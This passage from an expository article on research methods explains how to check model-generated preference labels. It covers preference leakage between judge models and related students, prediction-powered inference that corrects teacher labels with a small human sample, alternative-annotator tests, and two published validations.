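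Researchers should also repeat the comparison at several temperatures and report the share of labels that each temperature reverses. If one method leads at every error rate from 5% to 40%, they don't need to know exactly how noisy people are. If the leading method changes within that range, as it did near 10% for Sun and colleagues, they need an estimate of the human error rate. They can get a rough one by asking the same people the same questions twice, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

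Changing the temperature doesn't test marginal unbiasedness, because the labels still average to the probability they are meant to represent. To test it, researchers have to make labels whose average is wrong. They can give each simulated annotator a different threshold for "slightly better", or add a bonus for length to the teacher's scores before labelling and then measure the student against the original scores. If finer grades still help, their benefit doesn't depend on exact unbiasedness. The test should include large training sets, because bias matters more once random noise averages out, as in the earlier example of annotators who all overused "slightly better".

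### Unrelated teachers and preference leakage

A study can pass all of these checks even if its teacher has odd preferences. Repeating the experiment with several teachers shows whether the result depends on one of them. The teachers should differ in both their base models and their preference data, since Christian and colleagues found that reward models kept biases from their base models even after identical training. Each student should also get a score from a teacher that didn't label its data.

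In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured what can happen without that precaution. The title refers to a judge model's bias toward students of a related model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each write responses to the same 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of responses. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged the students against one another on two benchmarks.

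Let WR(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i. The leakage score for two models is

PLS(i, j) = ½ [ (WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i) ]

AVG(i, j) = (WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)) / 2

If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%, both students average 50% and the score is 20%. If the judges agree, the score is zero. The averages over the two benchmarks were:

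| Judges, each with its own student | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both high-scoring combinations included Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar enough preferences that each rated the other's student as highly as its own, so a low score doesn't prove that two judges are free of bias.

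Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judges were related to the models that wrote the training data, using GPT-4o, Gemini and the Mistral students:

| Relation between judge and data generator | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, different model | 8.9% |
| Same developer, older series | 2.8% |

In the main experiment, students learned to write like the generator. In the variant closest to reward learning from a teacher, the generators only chose between two responses, and the students learned from those choices through direct preference optimization. The leakage score fell to 5.2%, which would mean win rates of 52.6% and 47.4% in the symmetrical example. This bias is small, but PPO's lead over best-of-n in AlpacaFarm's simulation was even smaller, at 1.8 points.

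Judges favour their own students' responses partly for their style. When another model rewrote the responses to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges couldn't reliably recognize their own students' responses when asked, so a researcher can't detect the problem by asking the judge.

A leakage score doesn't show which judge is wrong, because it is computed without human judgments. Li and colleagues therefore also collected pairs of responses that people had judged, with one response in each pair from a student of GPT-4. GPT-4 wrongly favoured its student 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly favoured the other response. Adjusting GPT-4's scores with a held-out set reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

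Using a judge from another model family is therefore an easy safeguard, and the gold-model studies that used one family for every model didn't have it. It can't detect a preference that all the models share, such as a preference for long answers.

### Correcting a large synthetic sample with a small human one

A test set labelled only by people can catch a shared error of this kind. The researchers shouldn't drop pairs on which reward models disagree with the human label, because that would bring the models' preferences back into the test. They also need enough pairs to detect the differences between students. Suppose two students differ in accuracy by two points, and only one of them is right on 10% of pairs. With n pairs, the difference has a standard error of about √(0.1/n), which is one point when n is 1,000.

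When that many human labels would cost too much, a smaller number can correct a large set of teacher judgments. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method that makes no assumptions about how the model produces its predictions. To estimate how often people prefer method A's responses to method B's, the formula is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σⱼ f(x̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

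Here f is 1 if the teacher prefers A's response and 0 otherwise, and y records a person's choice in the same way. The first sum covers N pairs that only the teacher has judged. The second covers n pairs that both the teacher and a person have judged, and measures how far the teacher's average is from the human average.

Suppose the teacher prefers A in 64% of 10,000 pairs. On 400 further pairs, the teacher prefers A in 63% and people do in 56%. The corrected estimate is

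0.64 + (0.56 − 0.63) = 0.57

Treating the 10,000 teacher labels as human labels would have given a narrow 95% confidence interval, 63% to 65%, centered on the wrong value.

How precise the corrected figure is depends on how often the teacher and people disagree about individual pairs. If they disagree on 25%, the standard error is

√(0.64 × 0.36 / 10,000 + (0.25 − 0.07²) / 400) = 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. The 400 human labels alone give √(0.56 × 0.44 / 400), which is also 2.5 points, so the 10,000 teacher labels have added nothing. With 10% disagreement the standard error falls to 1.6 points, about what 940 human labels would give by themselves.

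A refinement called *PPI++* (2023) prevents a poor teacher from making the estimate worse. For this problem it amounts to

θ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ + λ [ (1/N) Σⱼ f(x̃ⱼ) − (1/n) Σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

The weight λ depends on how well the teacher predicts the human labels. With λ = 1 this is the original formula, and with λ = 0 it ignores the teacher. For the same invented study, the standard errors in percentage points are:

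| Teacher and people disagree on | Original formula | Best λ | Human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of pairs | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 25% of pairs | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 35% of pairs | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

In AlpacaFarm, labels from a single GPT-4 prompt differed from the human majority on about 35% of pairs. Even the better formula would save very little human work with a judge that differs from people this often.

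The same arithmetic shows how many human labels a study needs. A standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,460 human labels alone, or about 1,240 when combined with 10,000 labels from a teacher that disagrees with humans 10% of the time. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that researchers who count predictions as if they were human labels will plan samples that are too small.

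The human-labelled pairs must be a random sample of the pairs the researchers care about, and the teacher must not have trained on their labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that otherwise the teacher's errors look smaller than they are and the intervals are too narrow. Liu and colleagues' teacher had trained on the whole Skywork collection, so its human judgments couldn't be used to correct the teacher. Researchers who have no suitable teacher and must train one on their few human labels can use a variant from *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). Zrnic and Candès report there that the variant gives more precise results than setting aside some of the labels for training.

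The correction also applies only to the judging. If methods A and B both learned from teacher labels, the 57% is an estimate of how often people prefer A's model to B's when both are trained on those labels. B could still win if both were trained on human labels.

### Whether a model can take an annotator's place

Researchers can also use a small human sample to decide whether a model's labels are good enough to replace an annotator's. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a test that compares the model with individual annotators. An agreement rate alone isn't enough, because people also disagree with one another and there is no accepted threshold for sufficient agreement. The test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

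The researchers leave out one annotator and check how well that person's answers match those of the others. They do the same for the model. Let ρᶠ be the share of items on which the model matches the others at least as well as the person does, and ρʰ the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Equal matches count towards both. The model beats the annotator if a significance test supports

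ρᶠ > ρʰ − ε

where ε is an allowance for the lower cost of the model's labels. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 when the annotators are crowdworkers, 0.15 when they are skilled and 0.2 when they are experts. The researchers repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests, and the model passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose that out of 100 pairs, the person matches the other annotators better on 20, the model does on 15, and they tie on the rest. Then the model does at least as well as the person on 80 pairs (ρᶠ = 0.80), and the person does at least as well as the model on 85 (ρʰ = 0.85). The gap of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.06. This would count in the model's favour if the annotators were experts, because the gap is clearly below the allowance of 0.2. It would be inconclusive if they were crowdworkers, because the gap is not clearly below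 the allowance of 0.1.

The dataset closest to preference labelling was MT-Bench, where experts compared pairs of conversations. None of the six models passed the test. GPT-4o matched the majority 68% of the time, while two experts agreed 66% of the time, so its labels may not have been worse than a person's. Calderon and colleagues point out that a model is less likely to pass when annotators often disagree, and each expert had judged only about 82 items on average. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence against a model in tasks where people often disagree.

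Another problem is that different people often label different pairs in a preference dataset. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, adapted the idea to such data. Their test repeatedly draws several human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and measures how much agreement within the panel falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. If agreement among people is 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement in the mixed panel has to stay above 0.34. In tests of 18 models on 20 datasets, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, and in 95 when each model used its best prompting method. About 100 items were often enough. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, and they note that a model can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators.

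Passing doesn't make a model's labels unbiased. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with a fixed set of answers, the ideal judge under their measure always gives the majority answer, which violates marginal unbiasedness whenever people are divided. Passing also doesn't guarantee that the model ranks methods correctly. AlpacaFarm's GPT-4 prompt ranked PPO and best-of-n in the wrong order despite human-level agreement.

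### Two published validations

Lee, Min and colleagues (2025), in *PanicToCalm*, trained a chatbot to help people through panic attacks. GPT-4o played the person in distress and rated the chatbot's replies, and the researchers turned its judgments into 19,103 preference pairs. To check these judgments, they asked three experts to choose the better response in 50 of the pairs. The majority of experts agreed with GPT-4o on 44 pairs (88%). The paper gives no confidence interval, but Wilson's method gives roughly 76% to 94%. At the lower end, the majority of experts would disagree with about one label in four.

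The pairs may also have been easier to judge than average, since the researchers built them from the highest- and lowest-rated candidate responses. Even so, the experts' chance-corrected agreement with one another was only 0.415, with an interval of 0.21 to 0.62, so a majority vote of three such experts is a rather unreliable standard.

Lee and colleagues also repeated part of the evaluation with Gemini as both the client and the judge, and the trained chatbot still did better. This makes it less likely that the chatbot had only learned to match GPT-4o's preferences. Three people with counselling backgrounds then compared the chatbot with GPT-4o, preferring the chatbot 66% of the time and GPT-4o 30% of the time. Three people who had experienced panic or anxiety disorders were evenly split, at 42% each. The simulator had played a client, but only experts had checked its preferences, so the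 88% may not show how well it represents clients.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a larger check in *TellOnce*. Their system learns lasting rules from a user's corrections to a coding agent, and in their experiments simulated users supplied most of the corrections. They tested the simulation procedure on 790 moments from the work of five AI researchers, who had corrected the agent at 357 of them and let it continue at 433. Averaged over the five people, the simulator spotted 95.3% of the real corrections and stayed silent at 94.0% of the other moments. Of the corrections it made, 86.4% matched a real one.

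That last figure depends on how common corrections are. In the test, they made up 45% of the moments. If people corrected an agent only one time in ten, the same detection rates would give

0.1 × 0.953 / (0.1 × 0.953 + 0.9 × 0.06) = 0.64

so more than a third of the simulated corrections would come at moments when a real person would have said nothing.

The simulator was also much better at predicting when a person would object than what the objection would be. Its feedback captured the preference behind a real correction only 66.8% of the time. This weakness would matter less in a study of how often users interrupt an agent, but TellOnce learns from the content of corrections. The 790 judgments come from only five people in one profession, so it is unclear how well the simulator would imitate anyone else.
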